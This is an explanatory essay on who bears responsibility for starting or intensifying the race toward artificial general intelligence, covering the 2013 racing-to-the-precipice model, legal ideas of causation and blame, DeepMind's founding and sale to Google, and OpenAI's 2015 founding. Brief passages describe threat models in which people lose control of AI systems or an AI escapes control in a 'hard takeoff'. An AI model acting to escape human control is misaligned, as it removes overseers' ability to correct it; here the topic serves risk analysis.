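# Responsibility for starting and intensifying the AI race

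## What an AI race is and what it takes to be blamed for one

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states speed up their work on artificial intelligence because they fear a rival will reach a goal first. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the leading companies, and the heads of all three have said publicly that they expect AGI, or something close to it, soon.

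People who think this competition is dangerous disagree about who is responsible for it. Some blame the founders of DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014. Others blame the people who founded OpenAI in 2015 or Anthropic in 2021, or the safety researchers whose work on language models helped turn those models into products. Still others blame the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, companies that publish their models' parameters for anyone to run, or politicians and executives who describe AI as a contest between the United States and China.

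Someone starts an AI race by creating rivalry where there was little, and intensifies one by adding rivals, speed or money to existing rivalry. To show that someone started a race, one has to show that there was little rivalry beforehand and that, without them, this would have remained true for some time. Intensifying a race is easier to prove, but it is a weaker charge because any number of people can intensify the same race.

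*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that no state gains by racing. It defines an actor as racing to AGI if its decisions about advanced AI are driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI faster than others. A race also needs a finish line, so ordinary competition between countries over economic growth is not a race. In the paper, the finish line is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The definition at the head of this section is looser because it counts any speeding up out of fear of a rival. Much of the dispute over whether a race exists depends on which definition one uses.

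### How a race can make AI more dangerous

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry mathematically. It first appeared as a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and a journal version followed in 2016.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level then determines the odds of success or disaster for everyone. If the winner chose 0.7, the project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of ending in disaster.

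A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e at 0 does not care who wins, while one with e at 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much ability matters compared with corner-cutting, so a team gains little by dropping precautions when µ is large. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

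Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and know each other's capabilities, which are 1.4 for the leader and 1.0 for the follower. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while staying ahead. If it chooses a safety level of 0.4, its score is 1.0. The follower can match that only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it gains nothing by trying. The leader wins with a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

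If the follower improves to 1.2, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, even though the follower still loses and never builds anything. If instead the lead stays at 0.4 and the enmity halves, the leader can raise safety to 0.8 and the risk drops to 20%.

A third team's effect on the risk depends on its capability relative to the original pair. A newcomer with a capability of 1.3 cuts the lead to 0.1 and raises the risk to 90%. One at 0.8 changes nothing, and one at 1.9 takes a lead of 0.5 and lowers the risk to 50%. Extra teams are bad on average because they tend to narrow the gap at the top, and the harm comes from those that enter close to the leader. This matters when a company is blamed for being "one more lab".

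The averages over all possible capabilities depend on what the teams know. With µ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, adding teams usually raises the danger, as expected, but so does giving them more information, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, has neither reason. But adding teams lowers the risk when capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, since only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely wins a crowded race. When enmity is low and capability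 matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. The risk is never higher when teams know nothing about capability than when they know more.

According to the paper, AI researchers in 2013 were close to this state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. If so, publicly demonstrating that a method works could worsen a race without adding a competitor. Founding a company, publishing a striking result and talking in ways that raise enmity are then different ways of doing harm.

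The information result is the least reliable part. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms decide how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports their finding that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The results probably differ because the teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and respond. A firm that can see its rival holding back has some reason to hold back too. Real companies probably sit between full secrecy and full openness. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this as a delay between when a company develops a capability and when its rivals can observe it.

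There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a contest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in a short, stylised race pushed players towards unsafe choices. The finding came from exploratory analysis, not a hypothesis fixed in advance, and the experiment focused on risks that players ran for themselves. It gives the general idea some support but provides little evidence about companies whose failures would affect everyone.

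The 2013 model gives the probability of disaster but not when the AI arrives. An act might bring AGI forward by two years without changing any team's safety level, and whether that counts as harm needs a separate argument.

### Causing a race and deserving blame for it

Most arguments about the AI race confuse causing harm with deserving blame. A careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van has caused an injury but may not deserve blame for it. A drunk driver deserves blame even if he gets home without hurting anyone.

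The usual conditions for holding a person responsible for an outcome are each harder to apply than they look. Something the person did or failed to do must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted under compulsion or in ignorance (Thompson, 2014, *Responsibility for Failures of Government*).

Lawyers in English-speaking countries mostly use the but-for test of causation, under which an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If a tenant leaves a tap running and the ceiling below collapses, the tenant caused the damage, because the ceiling would have held if the tap had been off. The answer depends on how one describes the harm. Few people could pass the test as a cause of AGI being built at all, but somewhat more might pass it as a cause of AGI arriving in one year rather than three years later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's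 *Causation in the Law* notes that courts treat merely hastening a harm that was about to happen anyway as a special case, in which something like the size of the defendant's contribution affects whether he can plead that he chose the lesser evil. The entry describes this practice as puzzling.

The but-for test fails under overdetermination, where each of several causes was enough to produce the harm. For example, two neighbours light bonfires, and the fires merge and burn down a shed that either fire would have destroyed alone. Removing one fire would not have saved the shed, so by the but-for test neither neighbour caused the loss. Courts reject this result and hold both neighbours liable if both were at fault.

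The most common defence in arguments about the AI race is replaceability, the claim that if one company had not launched a product, another might have done so six months later. This is not a complete defence in law, because liability falls on whoever actually caused the damage and not on whoever would otherwise have caused it. Replaceability still affects how much difference the act made, so someone who brought a launch forward by six months is responsible for that six-month difference.

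Harm from a race also comes about through other people's choices. OpenAI, for example, did not make Google's decisions. Anglo-American courts often hold that a later, free and seriously culpable act by someone else breaks the chain of causation, which would excuse most early actors. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this applies only if the later actor's motive did not come from the earlier one. In a race it often does, because rivals speed up in response to each other. An actor who supplied the motive cannot escape blame simply by pointing to the rival's free choice, although the rival is also responsible for that choice.

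An outcome is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the actor's position could have expected it. A guest whose walnut cake sets off another guest's allergy is unlucky if nobody had mentioned the allergy, but careless at best if he knew about it or ignored the line about nuts on the invitation. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* limits the excuse of ignorance to people who did not know and could not have known, so merely failing to find out does not excuse anyone. Nor does an actor have to have foreseen the details. Thompson's example is an executive who could not predict which procedure a drilling crew would skip, but who should have known that crews under pressure skip procedures. Likewise, nobody in 2015 needed to foresee ChatGPT to foresee that a well-funded rival might provoke a response. Applying this standard years later risks hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome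 more predictable once one knows it.

Intending a harm takes more than foreseeing it. A council digs up a street to replace a water main, knowing that the café on the corner will lose a month's trade. A competitor parks a lorry across the café's door to ruin it. The café owner loses the same money either way, but the competitor aimed at the loss, while the council accepted it as a side effect of something worth doing. People can still deserve blame for side effects they foresee, for instance if the council could have dug at night at little extra cost. That depends on whether the aim justified the harm and whether a less harmful way was open. Someone who founds a laboratory to make AI safer, expecting rivals to speed up as a result, should be judged by those same tests, and not as if the race had been their purpose.

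Finally, the number of people involved can make blame hard to assign. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. *Being implicated* gives a smaller example. A beam has pinned a man to the floor of his collapsed house. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear him and walk on. Lifting the beam would have taken two of them. All three behaved badly and the man died, but no single person's indifference explains his death, because he would have died even if that person had stopped.

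Thompson's remedy is to describe the outcome more narrowly. Even if nobody counts as the cause of all the damage from a vast oil spill, somebody failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. For the AI race, this means asking who brought in a particular rival, or who cut a particular safety test short to meet a launch date, instead of who caused the race. Thompson concedes that this approach has a limit, because the harm can exceed the total that one could fairly attribute to individuals. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think philosophers have been too quick to find such gaps in responsibility, and others have tried to divide responsibility by formula.

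### Whether there is a race, and whether it does harm

All of this assumes that a race is going on. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, took the ambitions of companies and governments as a sign that an "AI race or bidding war" had already begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) denied that there was a race. They argued that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, that talent still moved between leading laboratories and between countries, and that many of the best models were open-weight, with their parameters published. States in a true race for domination, they reasoned, would hardly tolerate any of this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still call it far from clear that the United States and China are racing, though they grant that many Americans now say so. Because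 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote the 2025 paper, this is more a restatement of their view than an independent judgment.

Their case is reasonable for states but much weaker for companies. Low government spending doesn't show how a company behaves when a competitor announces a product. On the looser definition, a single developer was racing if it moved up a launch or cut testing short out of fear of a rival, regardless of what the Chinese and US governments were doing. Records of particular decisions can show whether that happened.

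If no race between states is under way, somebody could still start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with two payoff tables, in which only the ranking of the numbers matters. On the view they oppose, two states that both hold back get 3 each, two that both race get 2 each, and a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it leads to a race with little need for anyone to provoke it. In their own version, the lone racer gets only 3, because they think winning is riskier and less decisive than enthusiasts suppose, and two racers get 1 each. A state now gains from racing only if its rival races, so its choice depends on what it believes the rival will do. An actor who persuades a rival that the race has begun may therefore bring it about. Blaming someone for starting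 a race makes much more sense with these payoffs than with the first set.

Blame also assumes that the race does harm, and some people deny that too. They argue that faster progress would bring medical and economic benefits sooner, and that safety researchers may need more capable systems to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report both arguments but conclude that racing sacrifices caution and raises the risk of catastrophe, including the risk that people lose control of the systems they build.

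Han and colleagues' results are more mixed. In their model, developers who ignore safety work faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Suppose ignoring safety makes a developer one and a half times as fast, and the prize for arriving first is large and near. If the chance of a setback is below about 33%, unsafe development is better even for the group as a whole. Above about 78%, developers choose safety without any pressure. Competition drives them to take risks that leave the group worse off only when the chance is between those figures. The figures apply only to the model, and a setback that wipes out developers' winnings is much milder than the disasters that worry Armstrong and colleagues. But the results show that a race can be harmless, or even useful, under some assumptions. Someone who accepts those assumptions could agree with every fact in the case against OpenAI or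 Anthropic and still think the company deserves thanks.

Anyone making a particular accusation therefore has to answer four questions. What did the accused do? What did they know and intend at the time, judging by what they wrote then rather than what they said once the outcome was clear? What did their act cause, rather than merely precede? What would probably have happened without it?

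## DeepMind's founding and its sale to Google, 2010–2014

DeepMind is the oldest of the companies that people commonly blame for the AI race. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video-game designer before he studied neuroscience. Legg was a machine-learning researcher, and Suleyman had set up a helpline for young Muslims in distress.

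Their business plan was to solve intelligence, by which they meant building AGI, and then use it to solve everything else. In an interview at Stanford, published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that the plan confused the few venture capitalists he could find in Britain.

Hassabis had better luck in California. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel, according to millicosm in *Book Review*. Thiel put in $2 million for half of the company, said the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who discussed his biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026) in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. Mallaby thinks nobody else would have invested, because a first product was clearly more than a decade away. Many of the best-known scenes from these years are Hassabis's own memories, retold by Mallaby, who interviewed him for more than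 thirty hours and plainly admires him.

DeepMind nearly ran out of money before it got anything to work. Its first big project was a program that learned to play old Atari games from the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, without being given the ball's position. The program combined deep learning, in which layered neural networks find patterns in data, with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. For months it could not win a single point at Pong, and Hassabis wondered whether he had started ten or twenty years too early. It eventually won a point, and soon it was winning whole games.

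### The sale

Thiel's partners eventually stopped investing because they could see no product. Google was already interested, and Hassabis went to dinner with Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook partly to hurry Google along. As Mallaby tells it, Zuckerberg was thrilled by AI and said he wanted to buy the company. When Hassabis then brought up augmented reality and 3D printing, Zuckerberg was equally thrilled, and Hassabis decided Zuckerberg was not serious.

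Mallaby traces Elon Musk's interest in DeepMind to a conversation in which Musk said a colony on Mars would protect humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that an AI could build its own rocket and follow him there. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too. He later tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis turned him down because Musk lacked the necessary computers.

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography *Elon Musk* gives a different motive. In his account, Musk and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise money to stop Google's purchase, and Musk told Hassabis on a video call that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, should not control the future of AI. Mallaby puts more weight on Musk's wish to be the dominant industrialist of the century. Both may be true, but the difference matters for assigning blame. If Musk mainly feared Google, the sale gave him a reason to compete,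 but if he mainly wanted to own a leading AI company, he would probably have competed with whoever bought DeepMind.

Reports of the price range from about $500 million to $658 million. Efrati's *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (2014) put it at more than $500 million when the news broke, and Fortune's *Why Google bet ~$500 million on DeepMind* (2026) uses roughly that figure. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* gives $650 million, including $136 million for Hassabis. Mallaby gives £400 million, or $658 million.

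Hassabis seems to have sold DeepMind mainly because research on AGI needed more capital and computing power than investors would give a company with nothing to sell. Mallaby says Google went on to put nearly a billion dollars a year into DeepMind's research. Hassabis also made a fortune from the sale, but that seems to have mattered less to him. As a teenager, he had turned down a cheque worth more than $1 million in today's money, which his employer offered him to skip university and keep making games.

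### What became of the safety conditions

The founders attached conditions to the sale. Two people familiar with the deal told Efrati that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography names Suleyman as the founder who pressed hardest for the board. Hassabis also got Google to promise never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*.

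Neither condition achieved much. Isaacson reports that Page agreed to a safety council with Musk as a member, and that it met only once, at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The council was probably the promised board or some version of it. Musk's chief of staff at the time told Isaacson that Musk came away thinking the council was worthless. The military promise lasted longer but was no longer in place by 2025, and TIME found that Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel.

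The founders then tried to make DeepMind independent again. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the effort, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the company go. Google refused, as Mallaby recounts in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*. The attempt suggests that the founders did not think the 2014 terms gave them enough control.

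Google deserves much of the blame for letting its own promises lapse. But the founders sold the company before any outside body existed that could enforce those promises, and a buyer with a billion dollars a year to spend on research was always going to have more say than an advisory board. The board's failure may also have encouraged competition. If the board was meant to reassure powerful outsiders that Google could be trusted with AGI, it did not reassure Musk. According to Isaacson, Hoffman also attended the board's only meeting, and both he and Musk were among the first backers of OpenAI in 2015.

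### The hope for one careful laboratory

Hassabis says he never wanted a race. He told the Stanford audience that ten and fifteen years earlier he had been very worried that one would start as more companies and ambitious technology leaders realised how important AI would be. Ideally, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European governments fund together, with the best scientists criticising one another's ideas and testing each step. AGI might have arrived ten years later, he said, but people could have had much of the benefit early from specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

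Rosa Del Mar's *Race Dynamics And Safety Coordination Failure* (2026), a summary of a podcast with Mallaby, describes a bolder version of this hope, in which Hassabis wanted a "singleton", a single laboratory that would build AGI on humanity's behalf. The summary is a weak source. Unlike CERN, which belongs to many governments, a singleton could belong to one company.

These recollections date from 2026, when Hassabis had good reason to remember having been worried. But there is some evidence from the time. Mallaby told Persuasion that Hassabis and Legg first met at a lecture on AI safety, and in a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. So the founders knew early on that their project could be dangerous. It is harder to show that in 2010 they had a plan for keeping rivals out or bringing them in.

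The hope had some logic, because a team with a long lead has time to take precautions, and DeepMind had one. Mallaby says the company was so far ahead when OpenAI appeared that it was hardly worried, and that it stayed calm until ChatGPT was released. But a lead ends when a strong rival enters, and outsiders have little reason to welcome the success of a laboratory that belongs to one company.

Hassabis's actions also conflicted with his fears. He worried that ambitious technology leaders would realise how much AI mattered, yet between 2010 and 2014 he explained its importance to Thiel, Musk, Zuckerberg and Page. Fortune reports that he told Page DeepMind could be the most important acquisition Google had ever made. Playing Facebook against Google helped to get the deal done, but it also made two of the richest companies in the world aware that each might lose AGI to the other. He could hardly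 have raised the money otherwise, but he had an alternative to raising it. He told the Stanford audience that if the company had not worked out, he would have found a way to do the research in academia or elsewhere. That would have been slower, but by his own account he wanted a slower path.

### Whether founding DeepMind made AGI a goal for others

The first charge is that DeepMind's three founders, by starting a company to build AGI, turned a fringe ambition into a goal that other companies would pursue. The evidence supports this charge on one point, which is that there was very little rivalry in 2010. Investors did not understand the aim, and Mallaby describes the conference where Hassabis met Thiel as on the border between visionary and weird. He calls OpenAI, founded five years after DeepMind, "the first rival". If anyone in this story started the race, DeepMind's founders are the obvious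 candidates.

The five-year gap also counts against the charge, because DeepMind's founding did not by itself prompt anyone to chase it. Musk is the best example of someone DeepMind drew in, and Mallaby attributes this to a conversation with Hassabis. A single conversation, reported years later with a punchline, is weak evidence of what motivated Musk, although his later attempt to buy the company is consistent with Mallaby's account.

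In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, in ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising the contents of photographs. About 15% of its answers were wrong, against about 26% for the runner-up. The result showed that neural networks, which many researchers had dismissed, worked very well with enough data and fast enough chips. DeepMind had no part in AlexNet, which was another reason large companies were starting to take AI seriously.

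The companies reacted within months. The three Toronto researchers formed a small company and auctioned it. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and DeepMind, according to Cade Metz's 2021 book *Genius Makers*. Google won with a bid of $44 million and announced the purchase in March 2013. That December, Facebook hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, to run a new AI laboratory. By the time Google bought DeepMind, companies had been competing for deep-learning researchers for more than a year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* counted the purchase as Google's ninth robotics-related acquisition in little over a year. Google had about $56.5 billion to spend, and it would surely have spent some of it on AI if DeepMind had never existed.

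AlexNet's success explains why companies wanted AI researchers, but it doesn't fully explain why any of them wanted AGI. A company could pay millions for people to improve photo search or speech recognition without believing it was building a general intelligence. DeepMind said openly that its goal was AGI, and its Atari program gave outsiders some reason to think one method could learn many different tasks.

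But the techniques behind the present race came mostly from outside DeepMind. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that his only real scientific surprise in fifteen years was how well transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, learned language from the internet alone. He had expected a system to need experience of acting in a real or simulated world. DeepMind's early work on games therefore pursued a different route to AGI.

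Without DeepMind, someone would probably still have started a well-funded company to build AGI before the end of the 2010s. Deep learning was improving quickly, rich people were interested, and the idea of AGI was already circulating. DeepMind's founders plausibly brought that moment forward by a few years, though nobody can measure the difference confidently. That is a real contribution to the race, but a much smaller one than creating a race that would otherwise never have happened.

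### Whether the sale provoked a counterweight

The second charge is that by selling to Google in 2014, DeepMind's founders put the leading AGI project inside one of the world's richest technology companies and gave other people a reason to build a competitor. The chain of events is shorter than for the first charge. Musk failed to buy DeepMind in 2014. Sam Altman suggested to him in 2015 that they could set up a more virtuous rival to Google's project, as Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations. Mallaby told Persuasion that their early discussions were "a competitive safety thing", about being safer than DeepMind in particular.

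Windows Central reports a similar claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He says Hassabis's plan to build AGI safely with Google's resources collapsed because Musk, Altman and Sutskever feared that Hassabis would become a dictator. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years after its founding, so his account of what its founders thought in 2015 is second-hand. But he and Mallaby agree that mistrust of DeepMind under Google was part of the motive for founding OpenAI. If so, DeepMind's founders bear some responsibility for the rivalry that followed, even though OpenAI's founders chose it freely.

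The but-for test gives a less clear answer. If Facebook had won the bidding, DeepMind would still have belonged to a rich technology company, and critics would probably have feared Zuckerberg's control of AGI as much as Page's. If Musk had won, a contest between him and Google might have begun a year earlier than it did, because Google already employed Hinton and Sutskever, had its own deep-learning group, Google Brain, and had far more computing power. If DeepMind had stayed independent, it might have alarmed fewer people, but its investors were losing patience and Hoffman's billion dollars came only later. Mallaby doubts it could have paid for its research on its own.

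Google's hiring in 2013 weakens the charge further, because a person who feared in 2015 that Google would control AGI could point to Hinton's team and Google Brain as well as to DeepMind. Sutskever, OpenAI's first chief scientist, had worked in both of those groups. But of the three, only DeepMind had promised to build AGI, so its sale turned a general worry about Google's power into a specific worry that Google would control AGI.

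Most of the realistic alternatives to the 2014 sale would also have led to some rivalry. This makes the sale itself less blameworthy and places more of the responsibility on the founders' decision in 2010. They set out to build AGI in a company that had no product and needed enormous amounts of computing, so they could have foreseen that they would one day have to sell to someone very rich and that other rich people would object.

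### What Hassabis has said about the race since

Hassabis now describes the race as dangerous and himself as caught in it. In February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris where the United States and Britain declined to sign a joint statement, he told Axios (2025) that rules for AI work only if most countries agree to them. He thought such agreement was getting harder to reach, and saw the world's record on climate change as a bad sign.

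He was blunter at Stanford in June 2026, where he said AI was being developed in a far from ideal environment, with probably the most ferocious competition ever in the technology industry. He described a race between companies, for which it was close to life or death, and another between countries, chiefly the United States and China. He said the heads of the laboratories discuss safety with one another and none of them wants a catastrophe, but they are in a prisoner's dilemma because whoever takes longer to make a system safe loses ground to whoever simply releases it. He wanted governments to step in with rules that could change as fast as the technology.

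When he explained how things had gone wrong, he pointed to chatbots. Language models turned AI into a commercial product that companies could improve by spending more on engineering and computers, and he thought this ended the chance of a slower, more scientific path. Much of this is true, but his answer did not mention DeepMind's sale to Google, and it treated chatbots as an outside event. OpenAI, which released ChatGPT, was created partly because its founders did not want Google and DeepMind to build AGI alone.

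Some critics think Hassabis wanted to win all along. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism is that Hassabis is so consumed with being the person who brings AI to the world that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Mallaby is more forgiving. His book, as quoted in Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, says that Hassabis's goal is scientific enlightenment, not money or power. But a person can want AGI for the sake of science and also badly want to be the one who builds it, and the second wish is enough to keep a race going.

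Mallaby also defends Hassabis for continuing to build AGI while warning of its dangers. He argues that if Hassabis left to become a physics professor at Princeton, others would go on building it, and the industry would lose someone who cares about safety. This is a fair argument about 2026, when several companies could take Hassabis's place, but a much weaker justification for founding DeepMind in 2010, when hardly anyone else was trying to build AGI.

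## OpenAI's founding, 2015

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit. It was the second well-funded laboratory set up to build AGI, five years after DeepMind. Its main founders were Elon Musk; Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, an engineer who became OpenAI's president; and Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to lead its research. A race requires at least two competitors, so the case that these four started one is stronger than the case that Hassabis did.

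They also left an unusually full record of their motives, because they later fell out and Musk sued the others. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* gathers emails and texts from court documents and from blog posts OpenAI published in March and December 2024.

### What the lawsuit decided

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, saying that Altman and Brockman had taken about $38 million from him for a charity and then turned the charity into a business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the money came with no promise that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, and that Musk had pushed for a for-profit company and tried to control it (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

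The trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that nine advisory jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted their finding and dismissed his claims. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jurors did not rule on the merits of his allegations, as Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026) notes, and Musk said he would appeal.

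A ruling on the merits would have revealed little about the AI race either, because the court had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise to Musk as a donor. Whether they kept their promises to him doesn't show whether they started a dangerous race or affected any other laboratory. Musk, who brought the case, is also among those blamed for the race.

The case is useful here because it made documents public, though both sides had reasons to choose them carefully. OpenAI's blog posts, for example, focus on messages in which Musk agrees that the company needs far more money. Many emails are partly redacted, and the founders settled some important matters by phone. The documents are therefore good evidence of what the founders told one another but weaker evidence of what they left out.

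### Getting there before Google

Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. Musk answered two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

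Altman was making the replaceability argument before OpenAI was founded. He asked whether AI could be stopped, decided it could not, and then turned to who should build it. In his message, he did not consider whether AI could be slowed down, or whether a second laboratory would speed it up. Those questions were more important, because even if AI was going to be built eventually, a second laboratory could make it happen sooner.

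A month later, on 24 June, Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He proposed a five-person governing board made up of himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that was unclear. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

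In May, Altman had promised that the project would support all regulation. He also had a letter on regulating AI, but he advised waiting to release it until the laboratory was running. So the founders wanted AI companies to be regulated, but they wanted to set up their own first.

The word "first" appears in both of Altman's proposals. OpenAI's founders were planning to race from their first email exchange, even by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's strict test, which asks whether reaching AGI first is the main motive. They would have said they were racing for everyone's benefit. Brockman, writing to Musk on 22 November 2015, hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group" and to turn the conversation towards humanity winning, whichever company was ahead.

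Musk replied that evening that OpenAI needed a much bigger figure than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a commitment of $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not give. Fortune (2024) reported that, by OpenAI's own count, the non-profit received under $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else together. In its announcement, OpenAI therefore told rivals that it had several times the money it ever received as a charity.

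The contest for staff began before the launch. On 11 December, the day of the announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to try to kill it. He wanted to raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year in response. Altman was passing on a rumour, but it is hard to reconcile with Mallaby's account, in which DeepMind was hardly worried by OpenAI at this stage. Brockman recorded in February 2016 that each member of the founding team did receive an extra $100,000 the day after the launch, in return for a personal promise to ignore other offers.

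### The fear of Hassabis

Musk's messages from the next few months are mostly about DeepMind. On 19 February 2016 he guessed that its chance of building "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought a DeepMind win would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind".

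The others shared at least some of this fear. On 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." The email largely confirms Kokotajlo's second-hand account. The basis for the fear is less clear, because the released messages don't cite anything Hassabis had done or said to suggest he wanted to rule anyone. His reported hope for a single laboratory that would build AGI for humanity may have been enough to cause it, since outsiders had only his word for how he would use AGI.

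The email was mainly about Musk. The founders were negotiating over a new for-profit company, and a week earlier Musk had written that he "would unequivocally have initial control" of it, though he expected this to change quickly. Brockman and Sutskever told him that the structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI, and that it made no sense to guard against one possible dictator by creating another. They also had doubts about Altman and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough.

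This exchange weakens the founders' original case. Altman assumed in his proposal that AGI would be safer with someone other than Google, but a little over two years later two of the four founders were afraid of what another founder might do with it. In any organisation that expects to build AGI, the people in control might misuse it, and setting up a second organisation does not remove that risk.

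### Warnings about openness

At its launch, OpenAI promised to share its work. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, and Musk thought that many AIs would probably be better than a few. Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published the best-known objection. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) imagines two developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral wants only to finish first, and would do so from an equal start because testing takes time. The best hope is that the most capable researchers join Dr. Good and give him a lead. If Dr. Good then publishes everything he has learned, Dr. Amoral can download it and skip the tests, so the least careful developer in the world determines how fast AI is built.

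Alexander granted that openness stops one owner of the only powerful AI from dominating everyone else. In his view, whether this benefit outweighs the danger depends on how AI develops. If it improves slowly and people can control it easily, many roughly equal AIs might keep one another in check, and OpenAI's plan makes sense. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from far below human ability to far above it within weeks. Spreading AI widely would then help little, because there would be hardly any time between the first useful AI and one that nobody controls. He also thought that even a bad monopoly was a much smaller danger than extinction, and that a government would probably break up a company that grew too powerful.

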